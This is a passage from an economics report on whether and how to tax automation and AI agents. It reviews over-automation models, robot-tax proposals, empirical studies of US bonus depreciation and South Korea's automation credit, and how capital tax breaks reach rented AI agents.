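In the model, several identical firms decide how many tasks to hand to AI. Using the paper's illustrative proportions, suppose a worker earning $60,000 does each task and AI could do it for $18,000, saving the firm $42,000. Laid-off workers recover 30% of their income through new jobs or benefits. They lose the other $42,000, half of which they would have spent on the industry's products, so each layoff costs the industry $21,000 in sales. If there are seven firms, the one that automates loses only $3,000 of those sales, and the other six lose the rest.

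Integrating AI becomes harder with each additional task, up to a cost of $60,000 for the last one. Each firm therefore automates until the cost of integration reaches $39,000, which is the $42,000 saving minus its own $3,000 loss of sales. That point comes at 65% of tasks. If the seven firms could make a binding agreement, they would count the whole $21,000 and stop at 35%. The difference, which the authors call the over-automation wedge, is

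d × (1 − 1/N) ÷ k

where d is the industry's loss of sales per layoff, N is the number of firms and k is the cost of integrating the last task. The wedge is zero for a monopolist, which bears the whole loss, and grows with the number of competitors. Without a binding agreement, no firm can gain by holding back, because it would still lose sales to the others' layoffs.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a tax on profits doesn't change how much firms automate. If the government takes 20% of profit, each firm keeps 80% of whatever it earns, so the choice that maximizes profit before tax also maximizes it after tax. This is consistent with the Brookings model because the two taxes work differently. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let firms subtract the full cost of AI before paying tax, much as expensing does, while the Brookings capital tax raises the cost of each machine.

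They recommend a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm that an activity does to others. In the example, the tax would be $18,000 per automated task, the sales that the other six firms lose. That would double the cost of using AI, so the tax is much larger than any in the Brookings simulations.

The argument depends on money leaving the industry when people lose their jobs. In the basic version, the firms' owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If they spent half, the problem would disappear at these numbers, though the required share is higher where AI saves less. The firms also produce as much after the layoffs as before, so lower spending leads to lower prices. That benefits customers, but the measure of the loss includes only wages and profits.

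The authors find that more productive AI makes the problem worse, because each firm automates further to take sales from the others, but none gains market share when they all do it. They acknowledge that their measure understates what consumers gain from the extra output. They also say that layoffs are not yet large enough for the effect to be easy to detect, and they present the model as identifying a vulnerability.

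### Workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi argue in *Inefficient Automation* that a government that can tax automation but can't give displaced workers all the help they need does better to slow automation, even if it has no wish to redistribute income. Displaced workers need time to move into other jobs, and many can't borrow enough to maintain their spending in the meantime. Firms ignore this hardship when they decide how quickly to automate.

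In the working-paper version, the best policy raises welfare by 4%, about ten times the gain from optimal taxes in the Brookings simulations. Slowing automation remains worthwhile even with generous social insurance. In the published version, Beraja and Zorzi explain that the harm comes early in the transition, when displaced workers run out of money. A gradual change gives them more time to move before that happens. The argument doesn't depend on the tax gap, so closing the gap would not remove the reason to slow automation.

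### Redistribution

A government may also tax machines to help the workers they replace. Ordinary income tax is a poor way to help them because a routine worker whose job is at risk pays the same rate as anyone else with the same income. A tax on robots raises the pay of routine workers relative to others, which can justify some loss of productive efficiency.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) find in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* that a robot tax should be temporary. It helps people who chose routine occupations long ago and can no longer switch. Younger people can choose other work, so once the older generation retires, the best tax rate is zero. In their article for VoxEU, an economics policy site, the best rate is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second and 1% in the third.

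In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning derive formulas for the best robot tax that use evidence on how robots affect wages at different income levels. The resulting tax is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, according to MIT Economics' *Should we tax robots?*. They also show that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises, so more inequality is not enough to justify a higher robot tax.

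### Models of taxing AI itself

Most of these models treat robots and software alike, but *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) separates AI from other capital and cognitive workers from manual workers. It assumes that other capital raises cognitive wages relative to manual wages and that AI lowers them. In the model, the government wants to redistribute income, but better-paid workers can avoid its taxes by working less and earning as little as the people it wants to help.

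Suppose a programmer earns $40 an hour and a cleaner earns $20. The programmer can match the cleaner's weekly pay of $800 in 20 hours. If AI reduces the programmer's wage to $25, matching that pay takes 32 hours, so cutting hours is less tempting and the government can redistribute more easily. In this situation the best policy is to subsidize AI and tax ordinary capital.

If AI continues to improve, cognitive wages may fall below manual wages. The government then wants to redistribute from manual to cognitive workers, and AI makes this harder by widening the pay gap. The best policy therefore reverses, to a tax on AI and a subsidy for ordinary capital. Formally, the reversal happens when manual workers become the group tempted to earn less. The paper describes this as the moment when cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, although nobody in the model can switch because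 each person's type is fixed.

The model gives the direction of the tax but not its size. It also shows that a tax gap does not by itself justify a tax on AI. Growiec and colleagues would subsidize AI as long as cognitive workers remain better paid, whereas the Brookings model, which has only one kind of worker, implies a higher tax on all capital.

The effect of an AI tax could also fade over time. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare ways to share income as AI takes over more work. They find that a token tax may reduce inequality more than a capital tax in the short run, because the ownership of AI is so concentrated. As AI software becomes abundant, they expect growth to be limited by the tasks people still do or by the supply of computers and robots. AI services' share of income would then fall toward zero, leaving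 little for a token tax to redistribute. If AI could do every essential task, nearly all income would go to the owners of physical capital, so Growiec et al. favor taxing that capital or giving everyone a share in it.

### Highly productive agents

The argument for limiting automation when labor is taxed more heavily than capital depends on firms saving almost nothing from the last task they automate. This follows if suitable machines exist for every task and only their cost holds firms back. The Brookings paper includes an exception in a footnote. If firms want to automate more tasks but no machine can yet do them, even the last automated task may save them a lot, and the argument may fail.

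AI agents could easily fit this exception, since a new model may do a job that no earlier software could do, at a fraction of the worker's wage. Suppose a job costs an employer $60,000 in total. With a labor tax of 25.5% and a friction of 15%, the worker would have been willing to do it for about $38,000. An agent that does the job for $56,000 saves the firm money but costs society far more than the worker's time is worth. A 10.15% automation tax would stop the firm from renting it. An agent that costs $3,000 is well worth using even after counting the lost tax revenue and the worker's loss, and the firm would rent it with or without the automation tax.

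On the other hand, the simulations could understate the effect of taxes. They find a small effect because they assume that machines' advantage over workers shrinks quickly from one task to the next, and the estimates behind that assumption predate AI agents. If one agent could do many kinds of office work about equally well, and cost nearly as much as an employee once setup, checking and mistakes are included, a small tax difference could determine whether firms automate many of those tasks.

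The arguments about lost demand and borrowing hold even when the savings from automation are large. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find too much automation even when AI is highly productive, and an agent that can do many jobs cheaply would displace people faster than they could find other work. For such agents, the models therefore support slowing automation more because of what happens to displaced workers than because of the tax gap.

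## What firms did when taxes on machines or workers changed

In the models, firms buy more machines when the tax on capital falls. Economists have tested this by studying tax changes that affected some firms more than others. Most of the evidence comes from US tax breaks for equipment since 2001 and from South Korea, which cut a tax credit for automation in 2018. In both countries, firms changed their investment a great deal after tax changes worth only about 2% of a machine's price. The effects on jobs are less clear and differ between kinds of worker.

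### Comparing firms before and after a tax change

Congress has tended to introduce tax breaks for equipment during recessions, when firms are cutting their spending anyway. Simply comparing investment before and after would therefore make the tax break look useless or even harmful. Economists avoid this problem with a method called difference-in-differences. They compare a treated group, which the tax change affects strongly, with a control group, which it affects little or not at all. The estimated effect is the change in the treated group minus the change in the control group.

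Suppose a government gives a tax break for ovens but not for delivery vans, just as a recession begins. Bakeries cut their yearly investment from $100 million to $90 million, and courier firms cut theirs from $100 million to $80 million. If bakeries would otherwise have made the same cut as courier firms, the tax break raised their investment from $80 million to $90 million, or by 12.5%. Someone who looked only at bakeries would see investment fall and might conclude that the tax break had failed.

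The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tax break. Economists can't observe that, but they can check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. They can also run a placebo test, which looks for an effect where the tax break shouldn't have one. For example, if bakeries also started spending more on land, which the tax break doesn't cover, something else may have been helping them.

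The method measures only the difference between treated and control firms, which is a serious limitation for the results on jobs. If treated firms hire 5% more people by taking customers from control firms, which then employ 5% fewer, the estimate is 10% even though total employment hasn't changed.

### Investment under US bonus depreciation

*Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Zwick and Mahon, 2017) is the best-known study of bonus depreciation. It uses the tax returns of more than 120,000 US companies from 1993 to 2010. Starting in 2001, Congress let firms deduct 30% of the cost of new equipment immediately, and it raised the share to 50% from 2003 until the end of 2004. It brought the 50% deduction back in 2008 and raised it to 100% for late 2010 and 2011.

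Every industry could use bonus depreciation, but some gained more from it than others. Firms could already deduct the cost of a computer over about five years, so deducting it earlier gained them little. They gained more on telephone lines and heavy machinery, which normally took longer to deduct. The treated group therefore consisted of industries that buy mostly long-lived equipment, such as telecommunications and food manufacturing. The control group included professional services and electronics makers, which buy mostly short-lived equipment.

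Zwick and Mahon found that bonus depreciation raised investment in eligible equipment by 10.4% between 2001 and 2004 and by 16.9% between 2008 and 2010. The estimates rise to roughly 19% and 33% when every company counts equally, because small companies responded more strongly. Investment by the two groups they compared had moved together before 2001, and they found no detectable effect on buildings, which didn't qualify.

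These are large responses to a small saving. When the corporate tax rate was 35%, a 50% bonus raised the first-year tax saving on $1 million of computers from $70,000 to $210,000, but lowered the savings in later years by $140,000. For a company that discounted future savings at 7% a year, the change was worth only $20,000, or 2% of the price.

The extra $140,000 in the first year seems to have mattered more to many companies than the $20,000. Companies with tax losses, which had to wait for the benefit, did not respond. Small companies responded 95% more than large ones, and companies with little cash responded about two and a half times as strongly as those with plenty. A separate rule lets small businesses expense equipment up to a yearly limit, and many of them reported purchases within $250 of it. When Congress raised the limit, the cluster moved with it. Some of that clustering could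 come from how businesses report their purchases, but it shows that they pay attention to the rules.

How much a tax change alters a machine's yearly cost can therefore be a poor guide to how firms will react. A company short of cash may buy a machine this year because of the tax refund. The Brookings simulations, which predict small effects, do not include such companies.

Payrolls also grew faster in the industries that gained most from bonus depreciation, and those industries' spending on rented equipment did not fall. Companies don't appear to have cut their wage bills to pay for new machines. But payroll figures can't show whether companies hired more people or paid the same people more. Later studies looked at employment directly.

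### Jobs in US counties

Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, warned in 2010 that bonus depreciation would subsidize job cuts. *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior* (Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, 2019) tested this by comparing counties. It measured each county's exposure by the share of its employees in industries that buy long-lived equipment. In 2001 the share was 16% in Hunterdon County, New Jersey, and 56% in Atlantic County, 120 miles away. Hotels and restaurants accounted for a third of the jobs in these industries, so the study covers much more than factories.

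Employment rose more in the exposed counties. Over the following decade, a county at the 75th percentile of exposure had 2.1% more jobs, relative to 2001, than it would have had at the 25th percentile. The comparison accounts for national trends in each industry and for changes in each state, such as new state taxes.

Garrett and colleagues also estimated what each job cost the government. They scaled their county result up to the whole country and got 6.24 million jobs. The Treasury estimated the lost revenue at $311 billion, or about $50,000 per job. A lower estimate of $124 billion, which compares bonus depreciation with the ordinary tax schedule, gives about $20,000 per job. Both are far below the $162,851 per job in the Brookings simulations of capital tax cuts.

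The scaled-up number is hard to believe, because it would mean that a cut of about 2% in the price of equipment raised US employment by almost 6%. Some of the jobs in exposed counties could have come from other counties, and Garrett and colleagues say that their method can't show whether national employment rose or fell. The study is good evidence that bonus depreciation did not destroy jobs in the places that used it most, but weak evidence about the cost of creating jobs nationally.

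Nearly all the gain in jobs came by 2005. After Congress restored the tax break in 2008, companies increased their investment even more than before, but exposed counties gained no further jobs. Earnings per worker were about 0.5% lower on average in more exposed counties, and most of that drop came after 2008. Within exposed counties, the industries with the most automatable jobs hired the most people at first, then shed jobs faster than other industries after 2006.

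One possible reason is that companies came to expect the tax break to last. In 2002 many expected it to be temporary, so they replaced old equipment with new equipment that people would still use. After 2008 they may have expected it to continue and reorganized their work to use more machines and fewer people. Garrett and colleagues offer this interpretation but did not test it. If they are right, the permanent 100% deduction that Congress passed in July 2025 is more likely to lead companies to reorganize their work to use fewer people than to just replace old equipment.

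### Capital and workers in factories

Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, followed individual factories from 1997 to 2011, using confidential data from the Census Bureau. The group includes all three economists from the county study. They compared the third of factories that gained most from bonus depreciation with the rest. These were the effects by 2011:

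| Outcome | Change relative to other factories |
|---|---|
| Yearly investment | +15.8% |
| Total capital | +7.8% |
| All employees | +9.5% |
| Production workers | +11.5% |
| Other employees | +8.1% |
| Average earnings per worker | −2.7% |
| Productivity | No increase |

The rise in total capital shows that factories did not merely bring forward planned purchases. Average earnings fell because the new employees were more often young or less educated, not because existing workers took pay cuts. After adjustment for the mix of workers, the data rule out an increase in earnings of more than 1.7%.

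Employment grew slightly more than capital, so the number of machines per worker didn't rise as it should have if machines were replacing people. To explain why, Curtis and colleagues divide the effect of cheaper machines into two parts. The substitution effect is the change in how a factory makes a given amount of output, perhaps with more machines and fewer people. The scale effect arises because lower costs let the factory sell more, so it uses more of everything.

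They estimate that the scale effect alone increased the use of all inputs by about 10%, which accounts for 90% of the increase in production workers. The number of production workers grew by 11.5%, somewhat more than the scale effect, so cheaper machines also led factories to employ more production workers for the same output, which makes the two inputs complements. The number of other employees grew by 8.1%, a little less than the scale effect, which suggests that machines replaced a small part of their work.

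The tax break for machines increased investment more where labor was cheap, for instance in factories without unions. This also suggests that factories didn't buy machines mainly to avoid paying people, because the tax break would then have had the biggest effect where labor was expensive.

The result is consistent with the idea that automation can hurt workers. Bonus depreciation covered nearly all equipment, much of which needs someone to run it. A general tax break for equipment encourages firms to improve the machines they already use, which helps workers in the Brookings model, and to automate new tasks, which hurts them. In these factories, the gains to workers outweighed the losses.

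Curtis and colleagues found similar results in data for whole industries, including factories that opened or closed, so business taken from competitors in the same industry doesn't explain the increase. But they cite research by Acemoglu and Restrepo showing that robots can reduce employment across a local area even while the companies that buy them are hiring.

Other studies of tax breaks and subsidies disagree about their effect on jobs. Ohrn, who worked on both the county and the factory studies, had earlier studied states that copied bonus depreciation in their own taxes. Garrett and colleagues report that he found it increased investment but not employment. In Finland, Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri found that companies given a subsidy for new technology took on more workers, much as the US factories did. Braun (2026), in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, notes that the Finnish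 companies used the technology to make new products rather than to make old ones with fewer people.

### Routine and skilled jobs

Tuzel and Zhang (2021), in *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine‐Task Jobs*, looked at occupations within each workplace when states expanded a tax break for equipment. Eligible companies immediately bought more equipment and hired more skilled staff, then cut routine jobs up to two years later. These gains and losses largely offset each other, so total employment did not change significantly.

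The study examined Section 179, a tax break that lets small businesses deduct the full cost of equipment immediately, up to a limit. Congress raised the limit in steps, from $24,000 in 2002 to $500,000 in 2010, and each state decided whether to raise it for its own income tax. The study could therefore make two comparisons at once, between states that raised the limit and states that didn't, and between small businesses and companies too large to qualify. Anything else that affected all employers in a state, such as a local recession, should cancel out.

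In an earlier draft, Tuzel and Zhang (2018) report that raising a state's limit by $250,000 led eligible workplaces to increase their computers by an extra 1.7% a year. Over three years, these workplaces cut routine jobs by 6% and increased skilled jobs by about 3.5%. Routine jobs were those in the most repetitive fifth of the workforce and included bank tellers, assembly line workers and tax preparers. Skilled jobs, about 40% of the workforce, required a degree or at least two years of related experience. Because there were about twice as many skilled jobs as routine ones, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The number of janitors, drivers and others in less skilled but non-routine jobs did not change.

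These companies' total wage bill rose at first as they hired skilled people, then fell once the routine jobs had gone. A government that judged the policy after a year would have seen the hiring but not the loss of routine jobs.

The responses are surprisingly large given how little the companies saved. At a typical state tax rate, the higher limit was worth about $9 for every extra $1,000 of equipment. Some small businesses may have needed the cash, as in Zwick and Mahon's study, or the saving may have been enough to change a decision they were about to make. States that followed Congress may also have differed in some way that the comparison missed. Tuzel and Zhang warn against applying their estimates to larger tax changes or to the whole economy.

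Their results can still be consistent with those for factories. Production workers often operate the machines that a factory buys, while a tax preparer does work that a computer can take over. The effect of a tax break on jobs probably depends more on the kind of equipment than on the size of the break. A UK study of a similar incentive for small firms also found that computers mainly helped people in non-routine jobs.

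### South Korea's automation tax credit

US bonus depreciation applied to almost any equipment. South Korea had a credit specifically for automation, so its 2018 reform comes closer to a test of an automation tax. Companies could subtract a percentage of the cost of robots and other automated systems from their tax bill, in addition to the usual depreciation. These are the rates:

| Company size | Credit in 2017 | Credit from 2018 |
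|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 7% |
| Medium | 5% | 3% |
| Large | 3% | 1% |

A medium-sized company that spent $100,000 on robots received a tax credit of $5,000 before the reform and $3,000 afterwards. The press called the cut the world's first robot tax, although the government was still subsidizing robots. The cut was worth about as much as a 40% bonus depreciation deduction, according to Braun, who wrote a chapter on the reform with four other economists. A credit permanently reduces a company's tax, while bonus depreciation only lets it take deductions sooner.

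A new government introduced the reform to make larger companies pay more tax. It did not target companies that were automating quickly, which makes the comparison with small companies fairer. Small companies that belonged to a large business group also lost part of the credit, so the economists could compare companies of similar size whose credit differed because of who owned them.

No source records how many robots each Korean company bought, so the study used industry figures from the International Federation of Robotics for 2014 to 2021. Compared with the years before the reform, robot installations in Korean industries fell 28% relative to those in Japanese industries, according to the study's introduction, or 30.2% according to its detailed results. Within Korea, installations also fell more in industries where more companies had lost part of the credit.

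They then compared the accounts of treated companies and similar companies that kept the full credit. The treated companies cut their yearly investment by an amount equal to about 3% of their total assets. They invested less in physical assets, but their investment in intangible assets such as software did not change significantly.

This cut is too large to be the effect of the credit alone. The average company in the sample invested about 6% of its assets a year, so a cut of 3 percentage points means that a 2% change in the price of one kind of equipment halved all investment. Kang and colleagues studied the same reform with tax returns and found that almost 25% of large companies used the credit. If only a quarter of the treated companies had reacted, each would have had to cut investment by around 11% of its assets, almost twice what the average company invested in total.

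Something else must have been discouraging investment. The government also reduced research credits for large companies, cut a credit for safety equipment by 2 points and raised taxes on major shareholders. Braun suggests companies reacted partly to what they inferred from the reform about future policy. Japan's robot installations vary a lot from year to year, which is another problem with comparing Korea to Japan. A simpler version of the comparison also shows a fall in Korea, but the fall is not statistically significant.

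Korea's robot installations fell sharply, and the cut in the tax credit was probably one reason. But another country can't use the 28% figure to predict how much a 2% automation tax would slow automation at its own companies.

The effect on jobs is smaller and less certain. *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, a 2025 version of the study by Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, reported that affected companies increased employment. The 2026 version estimates an average increase of 2%, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. It finds a statistically significant increase, of about 4%, only among companies that are not financially constrained, meaning older and larger ones that can raise money easily. The estimate for constrained companies is 1.9%, but both estimates are too imprecise to show that the groups differ.

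The total wage bill did not rise significantly in either group, so the unconstrained companies may have hired mostly lower-paid workers. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern among companies with yearly revenue of 50 to 200 billion won (very roughly $40 million to $150 million). These companies employed about 3.8% more people after the reform, but earnings per worker fell.

### Evidence that the credit had caused waste

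A tax credit can cause waste by making a poor investment profitable. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and the work it saves is worth $97,000 to the company today. Without a credit, the company would lose $3,000 by buying it. With a 5% credit, the company gains $2,000, but only because taxpayers contribute $5,000. With a 3% credit, it breaks even. If the credit had led to many purchases like this one, companies should have performed better after the government reduced it, because they would have put their money to better use.

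Braun and her co-authors found signs of this among unconstrained companies. After the reform, these companies increased their sales and gross profit by about 6% and their operating profit by almost 19%, relative to the control group. They did not cut total investment, so the researchers infer that they moved money from robots into other equipment and hiring. Constrained companies cut investment and saw no significant change in sales or profit.

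The economists couldn't see what each company bought, which is the weakest part of their argument. They observed that unconstrained companies invested as much as before and earned more, but couldn't tell whether these companies had bought fewer robots. Larger and older companies might have done well after 2018 for other reasons.

The economists tried to strengthen the evidence for the link with an instrumental variable, a method that uses only the part of a change that comes from an outside cause. They used the reform to predict how much each company's investment would change, then checked whether companies with larger predicted changes performed differently. This works only if the reform changed investment, and among unconstrained companies it hardly did. The F-statistic, a common measure of how strongly the reform predicted investment, was 0.19 for these companies, and the usual rule of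 thumb is that it should be at least 10.

Because the first step is so weak, the estimates that depend on it are erratic. The estimated effect of investment on operating profit is about −627 in the year of the reform and +27 a year later, and neither number is plausible on the scale used. This part of the study therefore adds no evidence of waste.

The figures for constrained companies may be more informative. The reform clearly reduced investment in this group, with an F-statistic of about 12, but sales and profit did not fall noticeably over the next two years. Some of the lost investment may therefore have had little value, though the study doesn't use the figures this way. But two years is a short time to judge a machine that can last for ten, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real fall in sales or profit.

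Even if the credit did cause waste, Korea may be a special case. It had 1,000 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2021, compared with about 400 in Japan and Germany. After decades of subsidies, Korean companies had probably already automated the tasks where robots save the most. If so, an additional robot would be less useful in Korea than in a country with few robots. Braun concludes that taxes should generally treat all technologies alike, which counts against a special tax on robots as much as a special credit for them.

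### The cost of labor

All these reforms changed the cost of machines. Firms weigh that cost against the cost of workers, so the evidence is also relevant to taxes on labor.

Economists summarize this response with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much more capital firms use per worker when labor becomes more expensive relative to capital. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 10% rise in the relative cost of labor leads to about 5% more capital per worker. Curtis and colleagues cite a review by Chirinko that puts the elasticity between 0.4 and 0.6. They also cite an analysis of many studies whose average estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.3 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish more striking results.

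These values give a rough estimate of payroll tax's effect. If abolishing the employer's half made labor about 7% cheaper, firms would use about 2% less capital per worker with an elasticity of 0.3, and about 6% less with an elasticity of 0.9. If the saving went to workers as higher pay, as Michel's argument about payroll tax implies, the effect would be close to zero.

A higher payroll tax could even lead factories to use fewer machines. If machines and production workers are complements, the tax makes a factory's products more expensive, so the factory sells less and needs fewer of both. Employment would then fall without any automation, so a fall in employment after a payroll tax increase is poor evidence of automation unless investment also rises.

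When the minimum wage rises, employers can't recover the cost by paying the same workers less, so firms bear more of it than they do of most payroll tax increases. If labor costs do cause automation, the effect should be easiest to find in low-paid routine jobs. Tuzel and Zhang found that these were also the jobs that disappeared when equipment became cheaper.

### From factory machines to AI agents

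There is strong evidence that taxes affect investment in factory equipment, but weak evidence that tax breaks for equipment reduce total employment. AI agents differ from factory equipment in several ways, so it is risky to assume that the same holds for them.

Firms responded to bonus depreciation largely because it gave them cash in the year they bought a machine. A wholesaler that rents an AI agent to process invoices makes no large purchase, so it has no large deduction to bring forward. In a survey of small businesses, Tuzel and Zhang found that a higher expensing limit led firms to buy more equipment but not to lease more.

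The studies also provide little evidence about software itself. Zwick and Mahon measured how much more investment rose in industries with long-lived equipment than in the control group, industries that buy computers and other short-lived equipment. The Korean credit did cover software for managing orders, deliveries and sales, which is close to what the wholesaler's agent does, but investment in intangible assets didn't change noticeably when the credit fell. That category includes much besides eligible software, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed.

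The increase in factory jobs depended on machines that need people to run them. A factory that buys a second cutting machine usually needs someone to operate it, but a wholesaler that doubles the number of invoices its AI agent handles may not need another clerk. If the agent lowers the wholesaler's costs and sales rise, the wholesaler might hire more people in its warehouse, but those jobs would go to different workers from those who lost theirs.

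The study of routine jobs is therefore the closest guide, because it covers offices as well as factories and measures investment in computers. It suggests that a tax break for AI would reduce some jobs and increase others, with the losses coming later. But its data end in 2014, when computers could do only routine work. AI agents can now do parts of the skilled jobs that the study found had increased, such as programming and analysis, so past experience doesn't show which group would lose jobs.

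These studies also count people and machines but don't record who checks the machines' work. When an eligible business replaced a routine worker with a computer and hired a skilled worker, the new employee might have supervised the computer or done something unrelated. The same change in the job figures could therefore mean closer oversight at one firm and weaker oversight at another.

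## Whether tax breaks for capital reach rented AI agents

US bonus depreciation and the Korean credit went to firms that bought equipment. Most firms that use AI agents instead rent them, by subscription or by the token, and the agents run on another company's servers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in October 2026 that it had 11,900 business customers each bringing in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year earlier (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

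A firm generally can't claim depreciation on property it rents. The IRS's *Publication 946 (2024), How To Depreciate Property* explains that the deduction belongs to whoever bears the loss as the property wears out. A business that buys an information service lasting a year or less deducts the price as an ordinary expense. The wholesaler can deduct its agent's fee the same way, so depreciation rules can affect its choice between a person and a rented agent only by changing the fee.

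### A worker and an agent at the same price

Suppose the wholesaler can hire an accountant on a salary of $100,000 a year or rent an agent that does the same work for the same amount. The commentary *How the US Tax Code Subsidizes Artificial Cognition* uses these figures to argue that the tax code penalizes hiring people. The table adds corporate tax to the comparison.

| | Accountant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
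| Salary or fee | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $7,650 | None |
| Cost before corporate tax | $107,650 | $100,000 |
| Corporate tax saved at 21% | $22,607 | $21,000 |
| Cost after corporate tax | $85,043 | $79,000 |

The accountant costs 7.65% more than the agent both before and after corporate tax. A corporate rate of 35% would lower both costs, but the difference would still be 7.65%. The difference is also 7.65% for a firm that makes a loss and pays no corporate tax. Whatever the rate, the two options cost the same when the agent's fee is $107,650.

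The commentary also compares what the government collects from wages and from profits. Taxes withheld from pay came to about 27% of US wages in 2025, while corporate tax came to $484 billion on profits of about $4.1 trillion, or roughly 12%. Because these are average rates, they matter for the federal budget but not for the wholesaler's choice.

The accountant also pays $10,000 in income tax, at the 10% average rate in the Brookings paper, and $7,650 in payroll tax, which leaves $82,350 in take-home pay. Taxes take $25,300 of the $107,650 the wholesaler spends.

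How much of the $25,300 affects the wholesaler's choice depends on who bears it. If the accountant would insist on taking home $82,350 even without these taxes, the wholesaler bears the whole amount, and the taxes change the choice for any agent with a fee between $82,350 and $107,650. If workers bear three-quarters of the taxes through lower pay, removing them would cut the cost of the accountant only to $101,325, so they would matter only for agents priced between $101,325 and $107,650. If workers bear all of the taxes, as Michel thinks they very nearly do with the employer's payroll tax, the taxes make almost no difference to whether the wholesaler picks the accountant or the agent.

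### Sales tax and VAT on software

A tax on software can cancel the advantage that payroll tax gives an agent. Some US states charge sales tax on software that businesses rent over the internet. Where the rate is 8%, the $100,000 agent costs $108,000, slightly more than the accountant. The wholesaler can deduct the sales tax along with the fee, so corporate tax still doesn't change which one costs less.

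Most other rich countries charge value-added tax (VAT), which usually has no such effect because businesses can reclaim the VAT on what they buy. A British wholesaler that pays £100,000 plus 20% VAT for an agent gets the £20,000 back. Banks and insurers can reclaim much less, because most of their own services are exempt from VAT. A bank that could reclaim nothing would pay £120,000 for the same agent. It would pay £114,250 for an employee on a £100,000 salary, since employers' national insurance, the British payroll tax, is 15% of pay above £5,000. Taxes would then favor the employee, in an industry with a lot of office work that agents can do.

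### From server deductions to the price of tokens

Expensing applies to the servers behind a rented agent, but the deduction often goes to a company that the deployer never deals with. Cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* from the research group Epoch AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Anthropic's own capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Expensing lowers the wholesaler's fee only if the cloud company passes some of its tax saving on to Anthropic and Anthropic passes some on to the wholesaler.

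The illustrative calculation below estimates the largest tax saving that could reach the wholesaler. It assumes a 21% tax rate, an 8% discount rate and a cloud company with enough profit to use all its deductions.

Without expensing, firms would deduct the cost of servers on the ordinary schedule for five-year property, which includes servers according to ustax.tools' *MACRS 5-Year Property*. The schedule, which the textbook publisher Cengage reproduces, treats equipment as first used halfway through the first year, so the deductions run over six tax years. On $100,000 of servers, the deductions are $20,000, $32,000, $19,200, $11,520, $11,520 and $5,760. They save $21,000 in tax altogether, worth about $18,400 today if the first deduction comes immediately. Expensing saves the whole $21,000 now, so it is worth about $2,600 more, or 2.6% of the purchase price. At a 12% discount rate, this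 advantage would be 3.6% of the price.

The cloud company pays tax on the rent it charges, so it would need about $3,300 in extra rent to make up for an after-tax loss of $2,600. Expensing can therefore lower the rent on a server by up to 3.2%. The effect on token prices is smaller, because they also cover electricity, buildings, staff and profit.

Anthropic's accounts give an idea of how much of the fee for a rented AI agent pays for servers. Tully reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, or 48% of its $11.6 billion revenue. The research firm Sacra puts third-quarter computing and infrastructure costs at $9.86 billion, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts revenue for that quarter at $16.8 billion, so the share was about 59%. *The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, estimates that servers make up 60% of the cost of owning and running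 a large AI data center. Multiplying each quarter's share by 60% suggests that servers account for about 29% to 35% of the fee.

| Case | Part of the fee that pays for servers | Most that expensing could take off a $100,000 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 29% | $900 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 35% | $1,100 |
| Whole fee pays for servers | 100% | $3,200 |

The first two figures are probably higher than what customers save, because part of Anthropic's computing bill is the cloud companies' profit and part pays for training new models. On the other hand, some power and cooling equipment may belong in a 15-year class, where expensing is worth about 8% of the price. Even if all construction costs other than servers fell into that class, the saving would stay below the $3,200 in the last row.

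Tax also affects the cost of servers much less than their lifespan does. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt data center costs about $8.5 billion a year, or about $13 billion if the computing equipment has to be replaced after three years.

### How much of the saving reaches customers

The calculation assumes that competition forces every company in the chain to pass on its whole saving, which is unlikely while computing power is scarce. According to Sacra, Anthropic attributed the third-quarter fall in its profit margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing that it had to buy at higher prices. When customers are competing for capacity, a cloud company with lower taxes has little reason to charge less. If cloud companies respond to the tax break by ordering more chips than manufacturers can supply, chip prices may rise and the manufacturers may keep much of the benefit.

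Long contracts could also delay the effect. Anthropic has signed agreements for $630 billion of computing and can't cancel about 70% of that amount. A change in depreciation rules would affect what it pays under those contracts only if they allow the price to change.

Expensing could matter more for the cash it provides than for its effect on prices. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion to build, and Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data center's cost. Expensing that equipment would cut the owner's tax by about $6.4 billion in the first year, compared with $1.3 billion under the ordinary depreciation schedule. Most of the difference is tax postponed to later years. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, estimate that a Senate bill to deny expensing to AI data centers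 would raise revenue at first but lose it from 2034 onward.

The big cloud companies have far better access to money than the small, cash-short firms that responded most to bonus depreciation. But in June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the cloud companies' combined capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. If expensing lets them build sooner, agents could become more widely available even if the rental fee hardly changes.

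### State exemptions and research

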